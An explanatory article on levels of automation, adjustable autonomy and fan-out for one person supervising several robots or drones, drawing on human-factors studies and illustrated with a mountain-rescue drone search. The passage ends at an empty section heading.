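# How much should one person delegate to a team of vehicles? Levels of automation and adjustable autonomy

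## What a supervisor of several vehicles delegates

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines, monitors them and intervenes when something goes wrong, while computers handle the moment-to-moment control. This lets one person look after several robots, drones or driverless cars, which nobody could steer by hand all at once. The *level of automation* is how much of a given decision or action the person hands over to the machine, from none to all. With *adjustable autonomy*, that level can change while the vehicles are at work.

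Suppose a mountain rescue coordinator is using five drones to look for a missing walker. Someone or something has to steer each drone, hold it level in the wind, plan its route, and assign a drone to each valley. Two of the drones might do better searching a wood together while the other three carry on alone. When a warm patch shows up on a heat-sensing camera, somebody has to judge whether it is a person, a sheep, or a rock warmed by the afternoon sun, and then decide whether to fly lower for a better look, drop a radio, or send eight volunteers up a hillside in the dark.

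The coordinator could in principle hand over any of these decisions. Machines have long handled steering and much of the routing. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) considered soldiers in charge of several air and ground robots. They thought that functions such as flight control, collision avoidance and path planning no longer posed major design problems, but that how far to automate information gathering and decision making was much less well understood.

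A supervisor who hands over the steering still has plenty to do. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) list five roles, which usually come in this order and may repeat during a task: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. In a drone search, that means marking the search area on a map, telling the drones to sweep it at 60 metres, watching them, taking over when drone 4 keeps circling a heated farmhouse, and remembering to exclude farmhouses next time. Chen and colleagues point out that harder tasks need more planning and instruction, and that the quality of this early work affects how much the supervisor has to monitor and intervene later.

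Supervisors have another job when vehicles can depart from the plan by themselves. Draper and van Breda, introducing a NATO group's work on uninhabited vehicles, expected that supervisors would have to judge quickly whether such a departure was appropriate and what it meant for the whole mission. If drone 2 leaves its valley to follow a stream, the coordinator has to make both judgments, even though nobody planned time for them.

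### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale for how much of a decision is left to the machine comes from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of remote craft, and proposed a ladder of levels. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Chen and colleagues give the ladder in the form it took in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Here it is in plainer words, with the coordinator's choice of a drone to inspect a warm patch as the example.

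| Level | Division between person and computer | Which drone inspects the warm patch? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The coordinator picks a drone and sends it |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The screen shows five drones with distance and battery charge |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few | The screen shows the two best placed |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | The screen shows drone 3; the coordinator sends it |
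| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | Drone 3 leaves when the coordinator presses "yes" |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | Drone 3 leaves after 20 seconds unless the coordinator presses "no" |
| 7 | The computer acts, then reports | Drone 3 leaves and a message appears |
| 8 | The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks | Drone 3 leaves; the coordinator can look up why |
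| 9 | The computer acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | Drone 3 leaves; a message appears only if the software rates the detour as important |
| 10 | The computer acts and takes no account of the person | Drone 3 leaves, and the coordinator has no say |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice. If the coordinator is busy and does nothing, drone 3 stays where it is at level 5 (management by consent) but goes at level 6 (management by exception). From level 7 upwards, the coordinator can no longer approve or veto the action beforehand, and the levels differ mostly in how much he or she finds out about it.

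Level 10 is rare in practice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect it only for simple control functions, because people keep responsibility for the outcome, commanders change their goals, and events occur that the automation cannot handle. Chen and colleagues add that a supervisor at that level only watches, and that people who only watch grow complacent and make mistakes.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* describes any framework of automation levels as a convenient way to sort the countless possible relationships between people and automation into a manageable set of categories. Critics later objected that Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose, though the two had never intended it to.

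### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number for the whole search team would hide a good deal. The drones may collect pictures entirely by themselves and still wait for permission before they descend. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by separating four functions, which they took from the stages in which people process information, and by letting each have its own level anywhere between manual and fully automatic:

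- *Information acquisition* is the gathering of data, here by pointing cameras and recording what they pick up.
- *Information analysis* turns the data into something usable, such as a map with the warm patches marked on it.
- *Decision selection* is the choice among possible actions, for instance which drone should take a closer look.
- *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo apply the model to THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles. They rate its automation as relatively high on the first three functions and low on the last, because a human controls the execution of a specific action. A plausible design for the drone search has a different profile.

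| Function | Drone search | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: the drones aim their cameras and record unaided | High |
| Information analysis | Fairly high: software marks warm patches, and the coordinator can open the original picture | High |
| Decision selection | Moderate (level 5): software proposes a drone, and the coordinator approves | High |
| Action implementation | High for flying the approved route, low for sending out volunteers | Low |

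The last row needs two ratings for the drones because "action" covers both a 400-metre flight and the work of a party of people on a dark hillside. Using the model properly means rating each task separately.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend a high level of automation for the first two functions, particularly where the software is very reliable. For decisions on which lives depend, they recommend a moderate level, with a human making the final choice, unless perfect reliability can be guaranteed, which they think is rarely possible. They reason that a tool that gathers and organises information keeps the raw data in view and leaves the user to weigh the options. A tool that recommends an answer does that weighing for the user, who may then stop looking for alternatives, so a wrong recommendation does more damage than a wrong piece of information.

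This advice is sensible, but the boundary it relies on, between analysis and decision selection, is blurry. If the heat-camera software shows only patches above a certain temperature, it has in effect decided that the cooler ones are not worth the coordinator's time, although a designer would classify the filter as analysis. THAAD also fits the advice only loosely, because its decision selection is highly automated even though lives are at stake, and the human check comes at the execution stage.

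### Capability, coordination and authority

Giving vehicles "more autonomy" can mean making each vehicle more capable, improving how well the vehicles coordinate, or giving them more authority to act without the supervisor's approval. These three can vary separately.

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, offer a way of measuring capability that leaves the human out altogether. Take every course of events that a robot's program could produce, from any starting situation, within a time limit. They call this set the robot's behaviour potential, *BP*. Those courses of events that reach a goal within the limit make up its success potential, *SP*. With vertical bars standing for the size of a set, they define

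fulfilment = |*SP*| / |*BP*|.

If a drone's program could lead to 1,000 different flights, and 900 of them cover the assigned valley before the battery runs down, its fulfilment is 0.9. It will need help on the other 100. Fulfilment depends heavily on the task. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner has a fulfilment of 1 for keeping a room cool, but it can do almost nothing else, so its behaviour potential is tiny. A manufacturer's claim that a drone "needs no help 99 percent of the time" is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which flights the manufacturer counted.

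Coordination is a property of the group, so five drones that each search well can still all search the same valley. *Team autonomy* is the ability of vehicles to coordinate towards a shared goal without step-by-step commands. It can make a team succeed where no member would have managed alone, but a team can also fail in ways that no single vehicle does. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of robots that collect pucks and carry them to a common home area. The robots crowd around the home area, and past some point each extra robot may slow the others down.

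Sheridan's ten-level scale describes authority. As Goodrich and colleagues observe, the levels assume some degree of capability and specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting a behaviour. A vehicle can have a lot of authority and little capability, or the reverse. A cheap drone that flies home on a low battery, whatever its pilot wants, has very high authority over that one decision but hardly any capability. A sophisticated drone that could search a whole valley alone may have to wait for approval at every step. The coordinator then becomes the bottleneck, and better onboard software will not speed up the search unless the rules about who approves what also change.

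### Changing the level during a mission

Adjustable autonomy means that the level of automation can change during operation, rather than being fixed by the designers. In *adaptable automation*, the operator changes the level. For example, before answering a long radio call, the coordinator switches the drones from level 5 to level 6 so that they won't sit waiting. In *adaptive automation*, the system changes the level itself. For example, when three requests have gone unanswered for a minute, the software moves the drones to level 6.

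Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo compare the drawbacks of having the operator change the level of automation and having the system change it. An operator who decides when to change the level has one more task, which is most unwelcome at the busy moments when a change would help. A system that makes the change itself spares the operator this work but is harder to predict. The coordinator who comes back from the radio call may not know which drones are still waiting for approval. Operators proud of their manual skill may also resent a computer that controls when they can use it.

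An adaptive system also needs something to trigger the change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list critical events in the mission, measurements of the operator's performance, measurements of the operator's body, predictions from a model of the operator, and mixtures of these. None is ideal. Designers have to foresee the critical events. Performance measurements can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to reveal a problem. Bodily signals are quicker, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that the sensors could withstand rough field use. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, still lists heart recordings, brain recordings and eye tracking as ways to decide when to adjust the automation, alongside the phase of flight and the pilot's task performance.

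The operator and the system can also share the decision to change the level, because that decision can itself be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early adaptive systems should either ask permission before taking over a task (level 5) or announce that they will take over unless the operator objects (level 6). They would let a system take over without asking only for specific safety responses or to protect the crew.

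Authors use these words differently. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls the general idea *flexible autonomy*, and other writers prefer *sliding autonomy*. Authors also classify the aircraft autopilot differently, even when they describe it in much the same way. Taylor's *What to Automate* (2013) treats it as an example of adaptable automation, because the pilot can adjust its level at any time. Vogl and colleagues classify it as *static* automation, because its level stays the same unless the pilot intervenes. Sheridan (2011) devoted part of an article to sharpening the distinctions between adaptive automation, level of automation and supervisory control, but the vocabulary still has not settled. It is usually quicker to ignore an author's label and ask who changes the level, and when.

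### Workload, situation awareness and trust

A level of automation that suits the vehicles can still be wrong for the person supervising them. Three concepts recur in assessments of how it affects that person.

*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on an operator relative to what they can handle. The same five drones may be a light load for an experienced coordinator and too much for a tired one. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* favours a similar definition, the match between the demands of the environment and the operator's capacity. It reports that most researchers find workload multifaceted and hard to define, and that no single measurement is likely to capture it. Too little work causes trouble too. Vogl and colleagues count boredom and monotony among the hazards of heavy automation. Automation can also add work at the worst time. Parasuraman, Barnes and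 Cosenzo describe pilots whose flight computer saves them effort during the quiet hours of a flight but has to be reprogrammed in the last minutes of the descent when air traffic control changes the runway.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The coordinator sees that drone 2 has 30 percent charge left, understands that this is too little to finish its valley, and expects a gap in the search six minutes from now. A coordinator who knew only the charge level would be surprised by the gap. Delegation tends to reduce this awareness. The National Academies' glossary calls this problem the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must.

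The same glossary defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Designers want *calibrated trust*, which is reliance on automation that matches how well it performs in the current situation. Suppose the software that detects people works well over open moor and badly under trees. A coordinator with calibrated trust accepts its all-clear on the moor and checks the woodland pictures personally. Over-reliance, also called misuse, means accepting the all-clear for the wood and leaving the walker there. Under-reliance, or disuse, means going through every picture of empty moor by eye while daylight runs out. The same person can make both errors on the same evening, so general confidence in the software is a poor guide. High reliability makes over-reliance more likely, because operators get out of the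 habit of checking for wrong advice when it is rare. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation.

### Five factors

How much the supervisor should delegate depends on the task, the person, the radio link and the team. Complex tasks take more planning and more attention per vehicle, which lowers *fan-out*, the number of vehicles one person can supervise at acceptable performance. Trust matters because a supervisor who rechecks every proposal in effect lowers the level of automation, whatever level the designers chose.

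Communication also limits a supervisor's control. *Latency* is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its display to the human, or between a command and its effect. If a drone starts a 20-second veto countdown on board and the link takes five seconds in each direction, the coordinator has ten seconds to decide. A drone that has lost its link behind a ridge cannot get approval.

If vehicles can form and dissolve groups, the coordinator can give one order to search the wood instead of three, but must keep track of which drones are in which group. It also matters whether the level of automation can change during the mission, because a level that suits dusk, when all five screens are quiet, may be wrong an hour later, when there are two warm patches to inspect and a battery is running low.

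## Choosing one fixed level: approval or veto over several simulated aircraft

The simplest way to decide how much to delegate is to choose one level of automation before the mission and keep it. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent (approval) and management by exception (veto). They had participants supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft, and varied how reliable the software's advice was.

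*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews this experiment and a 2004 follow-up by the same group. With up to four aircraft, management by consent gave the highest performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the advice became less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but trust was higher when participants took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

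Consent and exception have different effects once an operator falls behind. Suppose each aircraft makes one proposal a minute and a proper check takes ten seconds. Four aircraft need 40 seconds of checking a minute under either arrangement. Eight need 80 seconds, so the operator checks six proposals and misses two. Those two aircraft wait under consent but go ahead unchecked under exception. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, exception lets an unchecked mistake go ahead about every ten minutes. The veto reduces waiting, but an operator who wants to catch every mistake has just as much checking to do.

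Waiting for an operator's approval is sometimes more dangerous than letting the software act without it. Cummings and colleagues cite experiments from their own laboratory in which performance under management by consent dropped sharply as workload rose, and one in which management by exception improved the scheduling of several aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell found that when workload was low, operators' strategies changed little as the software gave them more help with decisions. So the advantage of consent in the experiments by Ruff and colleagues may not carry over to a busier mission or a larger team.

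### Flying, navigation and the mission

Supervising four aircraft can be a very different job depending on what the software already does. Cummings and colleagues divide the work into three nested control loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The navigation loop gets it to the right places on time and keeps it out of forbidden areas. The outermost, mission management, covers reading the sensors and deciding how to respond. For a search drone, these loops would mean staying level in the wind, following a route up the valley, and deciding whether a warm patch deserves a closer look. A fourth loop runs alongside these to check that the equipment is working properly, and busy operators tend to neglect it.

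The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since a drone can't follow a route unless it stays in the air. An operator who has to fly by hand must put flying first, which leaves little attention for navigation or the mission. Cummings and colleagues link many crashes of the Predator, a US military drone, to operators who were overloaded or focused on the wrong loop.

They compared nine sets of simulation results to see how automating each loop affected the number of vehicles one person could supervise. For each set, they took the largest number of vehicles that an operator had controlled effectively and estimated the level of automation in every loop. They merged some steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so "approval" below covers levels 4 and 5, "veto" is level 6, and "automatic" covers levels 7 to 10. Flying was automatic in all nine.

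| Simulated vehicles | Navigation | Mission management | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance aircraft, flying automated only | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot for navigation | Approval | Manual | 2 |
| The same, with automatic sound alerts | Manual | Approval | 2 |
| Aircraft in the experiments by Ruff and colleagues | Approval or veto | Approval | 4 |
| Combat aircraft that propose their own plans | Approval | Approval | 4 |
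| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Approval | A few options, or approval | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area for targets | Automatic | Approval or veto | 8 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | Veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Automatic | Approval | 12 |

Cummings and colleagues conclude that one operator can manage four or five vehicles with some automated help in navigation and management by consent for the mission, where the automation needs the operator's approval before it acts. They find that the number rises to between eight and twelve only when navigation or mission management uses management by exception, where the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it.

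Judging by their own table, the larger numbers seem to come more from taking the operator out of navigation than from replacing approval with a veto over the mission. The missile operators reached twelve, the highest number, while still approving decisions about the mission, but they had handed over navigation completely. Ruff and colleagues included a veto and are listed at four. If this reading is right, a supervisor can keep the right to approve important decisions and still manage a sizeable team, provided that such decisions are rare.

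The numbers are rough. Ruff and colleagues never tried more than four aircraft, so their "four" may only be where the experiment stopped. The missile figure is uncertain because Chen and colleagues report that study's limit as 16. The missiles also fly one way at high speed, which leaves little time or fuel to redirect them. The wide-area munitions relied on coordination abilities that no working system had in 2007, and airliners have pilots on board.

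Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the levels afterwards, to studies designed for other purposes. Most of those studies also relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. Performance judged acceptable can still be wasteful, as the group's own work on combat aircraft suggests. They combined an experiment with a model that penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by operators. Performance was best with two to four aircraft and fell markedly beyond about five. An air force that asked only how many aircraft an operator could cope with might choose five and miss more targets as a result.

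The type of aid also matters. In the experiments with small reconnaissance aircraft, sound alerts improved performance only on the tasks they covered. Automating a task improved performance on other tasks as well, presumably because it freed attention. But even perfectly reliable automation did not stop performance from falling when the workload rose.

### Approvals and vetoes that nobody really uses

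A veto helps little if the operator can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system was running under management by exception, and operators had about 15 seconds to veto its decision to fire, which is a short time to work out that the computer has misidentified a friendly aircraft. According to Cummings and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training on a very complex system.

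Cummings and colleagues class this as *automation bias*, over-reliance on a computer's recommendations. They consider management by exception useful for tasks such as shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to going out of control, where delay is dangerous and the right action is fairly clear. They consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is uncertain and other people are acting on their own intentions.

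Requiring approval doesn't prevent automation bias either, and an operator who approves everything out of habit turns management by consent into something close to full automation. In one of the studies of combat aircraft, operators had to accept or reject each plan, and they came to accept the "usually correct proposals" automatically. They destroyed more things that were not targets under the higher levels of automation. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and others in which software helped participants find and manage faults in a simulated system while they handled other tasks. The software improved their work overall, but about half of them followed it when it made a wrong diagnosis.

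### What happens when the automation fails

Participants in Manzey's experiment who had worked with the highest level of automation also did worse when they had to do the job by hand again. The main argument against a high fixed level is that the more automation improves ordinary performance, the worse people do when it breaks down. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

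*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, that tested the idea. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The degree rises when a function is automated at a higher level, or when the automation extends to a later function, for example from analysing information to choosing an action.

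The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that results always improved as automation increased, −1 means that they always got worse, and 0 means no consistent relation. Tau averaged +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to take over (nine experiments). Situation awareness also declined (−0.29), and people tended to report somewhat less workload.

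The contrast was much sharper in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the boundary at which Parasuraman and colleagues had advised caution. Their averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is tentative because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis.

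The researchers also found no level up to which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. That counts against the common advice to choose a medium level, which Manzey and his colleagues had themselves given in 2008 for jobs where people need to keep their manual skills.

It is unclear how well these averages apply to supervisors of several vehicles. Two of the 18 experiments used uninhabited aircraft. As automation increased, performance in routine work got worse in one and stayed the same in the other, although it was expected to improve. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students.

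Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

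Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not really tested the effect. A valve in the plant did not close, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures never failed. One would expect working software to help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more of it might help more. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which recorded whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. When the crews themselves rated how far the automation had left them out of the loop, their answers did fit the lumberjack pattern.

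The point about the valve is the most damaging, at least for choosing between approval and veto. A supervisor of drones needs protection against mistakes by the planning software, and the power plant study included no such mistakes. The study does show that skilled crews can keep track of a complex system while a computer does more of the procedural work, which is relevant to supervisors who have trained for years. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effect holds in complex real work.

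In a separate exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning went further. They doubted that anyone could use experimental data of this kind to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, and preferred to derive design principles from studies of realistic work. A more practical response, in slides on a NASA website, is to accept that more automation causes bigger problems when it fails, and to make its workings more transparent so that operators keep their situation awareness.

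### The case against numbered levels

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask which level is best. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, called studies of "levels of autonomy" unhelpful for design and even counter-productive. It said they drew designers' attention to the computer instead of how the computer and its supervisor work together, and gave the false impression that a vehicle could operate at one level for an entire mission. In a briefing on the same work, the Defense Science Board recommended that the Department of Defense "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

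The task force proposed a three-part framework to replace them. Designers would consider who is involved at each rank in the chain of command, how the work changes during the mission, and the trade-offs between design goals. They would then assign each mental task or responsibility to a person or a computer, and these assignments could differ between phases. In the mountain search, the drones might fly out to the valleys without asking anyone, propose closer looks for the coordinator to approve, and leave the decision to send volunteers to a more senior officer.

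Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, welcomed the recommendation and added their own objections. Like Goodrich and colleagues, they distinguished a machine's capability from its authority. NASA's early Mars rovers could do a good deal unaided, but mistakes would have been so serious that a large team of engineers managed them in detail. A single scale is a poor way to describe a machine with more capability than authority.

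It is also not always clear which of two arrangements is "higher". Suppose one program shows the coordinator two drones to choose from and hides the other three, while another shows all five and recommends one. The second is more automated on the ten-level scale because it narrows the choice to one, but the first hides information from the coordinator that the second shows.

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that when a machine takes over part of a job, the rest of the job changes, because automation creates new ways in which people and machines depend on each other. If software takes over choosing routes and the operator keeps a veto, for instance, the operator has new countdowns to watch. The researchers want designers to work out these dependencies and make sure each team member can observe, understand and predict what the others are doing. A designer following this advice would ask what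 the coordinator needs to see to judge a proposed detour, and how drone 3 will learn that the coordinator has changed the plan.

Defenders of levels can fairly answer some of these criticisms. The Defense Science Board itself wrote that people often misinterpret Sheridan's scale as meaning that a vehicle operates at a single level. By 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already allowed each function to have its own level. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that the model of trade-offs built on these ideas can be made simpler or more elaborate to meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Researchers studying failure also needed some way to rank systems by how automated they are, so that they could test whether performance suffers more when a more automated system fails.

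That ordering has limits, though. The method used in the 2014 meta-analysis could not determine which of two systems was more automated if one had a higher level of automation for gathering information and the other automated a later function at a lower level. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison, but designers of real systems often face it.

The Patriot case supports the critics' main point, but it doesn't make levels useless. "Level 6" correctly describes who could stop a missile and how. It leaves out the confusing displays and poor training that help explain why nobody did. Listing what the operators needed to know to use their veto would have exposed the problem more directly. Even with an analysis of teamwork, designers still have to decide what such a system does when the operator stays silent.

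A NATO task group proposed another alternative to a fixed division of labour. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, which introduced the group's work on uninhabited military vehicles, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) recommended high levels of automation for rigid tasks with little risk of failure, and advised against them for command and control. Designers write the rules for decision software in advance, so it can't resolve circumstances they didn't foresee, a weakness the group called *brittleness*. The group's proposed remedy was an "artificial cognitive unit", software that would share the work of supervising with the operator as a close partner. The two would have overlapping abilities, and the division of tasks could change with the situation. For example, while the coordinator was on the radio, the software might reroute two drones around bad weather, then explain what it had changed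 and why.

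## How task complexity limits the number of robots: the Brigham Young University experiments

Cummings and colleagues found their limits of four, eight or twelve vehicles by comparing other people's experiments. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah wanted to estimate the limit in advance, from measurements on a single robot.

They worked with two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably without human attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure of how autonomous a robot is. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to restore its performance. While one robot looks after itself, the operator can visit others, and NT/IT such visits fit into the gap. Counting the first robot as well gives the fan-out:

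N = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a search drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the coordinator's time. While it works alone, the coordinator can attend to six other drones for 15 seconds each, so the coordinator can handle seven drones in total.

Seven drones is an upper bound, and it leaves the coordinator no pause. Seven visits of 15 seconds take 105 seconds, which is exactly when the first drone needs help again. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five of these drones already take up 71 percent of the coordinator's time.

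The formula also assumes that all the robots are alike. For mixed teams, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others (*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*). If the coordinator has three of the drones above and adds an old one that can be left alone for only 30 seconds, the team fails this test, because visiting the other three takes 45 seconds. The coordinator could handle seven of the better drones but can't handle this team of four.

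Measured fan-out can be much lower than seven. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not.

### Time spent waiting

Robots don't ask for help at convenient intervals. Two drones may need the coordinator at once, or one may circle a farmhouse for a minute before anybody notices. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added a waiting time (WT), which covers both queues and problems that the operator has failed to spot:

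N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from seven to 90/30 + 1 = 4.

They measured the waits in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Each person had one of four planning aids, ranging from a plain table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem and 35 seconds when aircraft were queuing for the operator's attention. Under the heavier workload, including the waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the aid. The reduction was 36 percent even with the veto system, which should have eliminated most queues.

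One aid, which highlighted busy periods in the coming schedule and recommended changes to relieve them, made things worse. Operators who had it fixated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the aircraft, and then faced long queues late in the mission. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain, but unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting under both light and heavy workloads.

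The corrected formula also has a weakness. Waiting time grows with the number of vehicles because queues get longer, so a waiting time measured with four aircraft may be far too low for ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a more cautious upper limit and do not expect it to predict exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

### What a harder environment does

A drone may fly for 90 seconds without attention over open moor, but for only 60 among trees. Its operator may also need longer among trees to work out where it is and what has gone wrong, say 20 seconds instead of 15. The shorter neglect time alone would reduce the fan-out from seven to five, and the longer interaction time alone would reduce it to 5.5, which rounds down to five. Together, the two changes halve the ratio NT/IT and reduce the fan-out to four.

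There is better evidence that complexity reduces how long a robot can be neglected than that it lengthens interactions. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explain that clutter and branching routes make a robot less tolerant of neglect. They also treat the robot's recovery during an interaction as dependent on the complexity of its surroundings, but this doesn't establish how much longer an interaction takes. When Cummings and Mitchell raised the number of replanning events from seven to 13 in half an hour, the waits grew significantly but the time spent on each problem did not. With only 12 participants, they could easily have missed a modest increase.

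The number of drones one person can supervise also depends on what level of performance someone decides is acceptable. A coordinator who wants every drone to search at nearly its best speed must attend to each one often, but one who accepts slower searches can leave each drone alone for longer and handle more of them. A claim that one person can supervise seven drones therefore means little unless it specifies the terrain and the standard of performance.

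### Experiment 1: noticing a stuck robot

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) brings together four experiments with 80 participants in all. The robots were simulated, though the researchers checked most of the behaviours on physical ones. The paper contrasts attending to robots one at a time, as the fan-out formula assumes, with giving an order to a whole group by calling a play.

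In the first experiment, 16 people guided a robot through a maze to a series of goals while solving two-digit sums at the side of the screen. The sums stood in for the other robots that an operator would have to look after. Participants sometimes steered the robot directly and sometimes set waypoints, which are points on the map for the robot to visit in order. The robot occasionally got stuck, and in half of the conditions a sound and a flashing icon signaled this.

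People using waypoints were significantly slower to notice and help a stuck robot than people who steered, but only when there was no alert. The waypoints had freed them to concentrate on the sums, as intended, but they also stopped watching the robot. In terms of the formula, more automation lengthened the neglect time and, without an alert, the waiting time too. A designer who counted only the longer neglect time would overestimate how many robots the operator could manage.

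### Experiment 2: the "zone defense"

The second experiment tested a more elaborate prediction than the fan-out formula. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) first reported the experiment in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, where they predicted how quickly one person and three robots would collect nine goals scattered through a maze.

Operators could control a robot in two ways. In point-to-point control, the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction. In region-of-interest control, the operator dropped a marker on the map and the robot found its own way there. The researchers first had 13 people operate robots in both ways, with forced interruptions, and recorded how each robot's performance fell while the operator neglected it and recovered while the operator attended to it. Beyond a certain point, extra attention made a robot perform worse.

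They used these curves to work out which patterns of attention were possible. Suppose a robot reaches 90 percent of its ideal performance if it gets 40 percent of the operator's time, and 60 percent if it gets 30 percent. Three robots can't all have 40 percent, because that adds up to 120 percent. The best possible arrangement gives one robot 40 percent and the other two 30 percent each, for an average performance of 70 percent. They assumed that the operator finds the best arrangement. They then divided the distance each robot has to cover by its predicted speed to get the finishing time.

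Another 23 people then did the task with various mixtures of the two kinds of robot, in mazes with few, some or many dead ends. The predictions were good except in the hardest mazes with two or three point-to-point robots, where people finished much faster than predicted.

Participants had stopped working in the way the model assumed. Point-to-point robots in a difficult maze needed help so often that nobody could attend to them all in time, so participants gave up on sending each robot to its own goal and spread the robots around the maze, a tactic that Goodrich and colleagues call a "zone defense". If a goal appeared near a robot, the operator guided that robot to it. Goals far from any robot had to wait, and operators reconsidered which robots should go where each time a new goal appeared.

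This undermines the idea that a robot has a fixed fan-out. Under a zone defense, the operator can ignore a robot with no goal nearby, because its standing still no longer counts as a failure. The robot and the maze are the same, but the useful neglect time is longer because the operator now aims to collect goals with whichever robot is handy, rather than to keep all three busy.

The formula arguably never applied to this task. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues restrict it to independent robots, and one condition of independence is that no robot can do another's job. In the maze, any robot could collect any goal. The experiment also kept the team at three and measured finishing times, so it didn't find a larger fan-out directly. But the independence condition would also exclude most searches, since one drone can usually take over another's valley. Supervisors are likely to use this flexibility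 when they are overloaded, which is when an accurate prediction would be most useful.

### Why newer studies find the formula too generous

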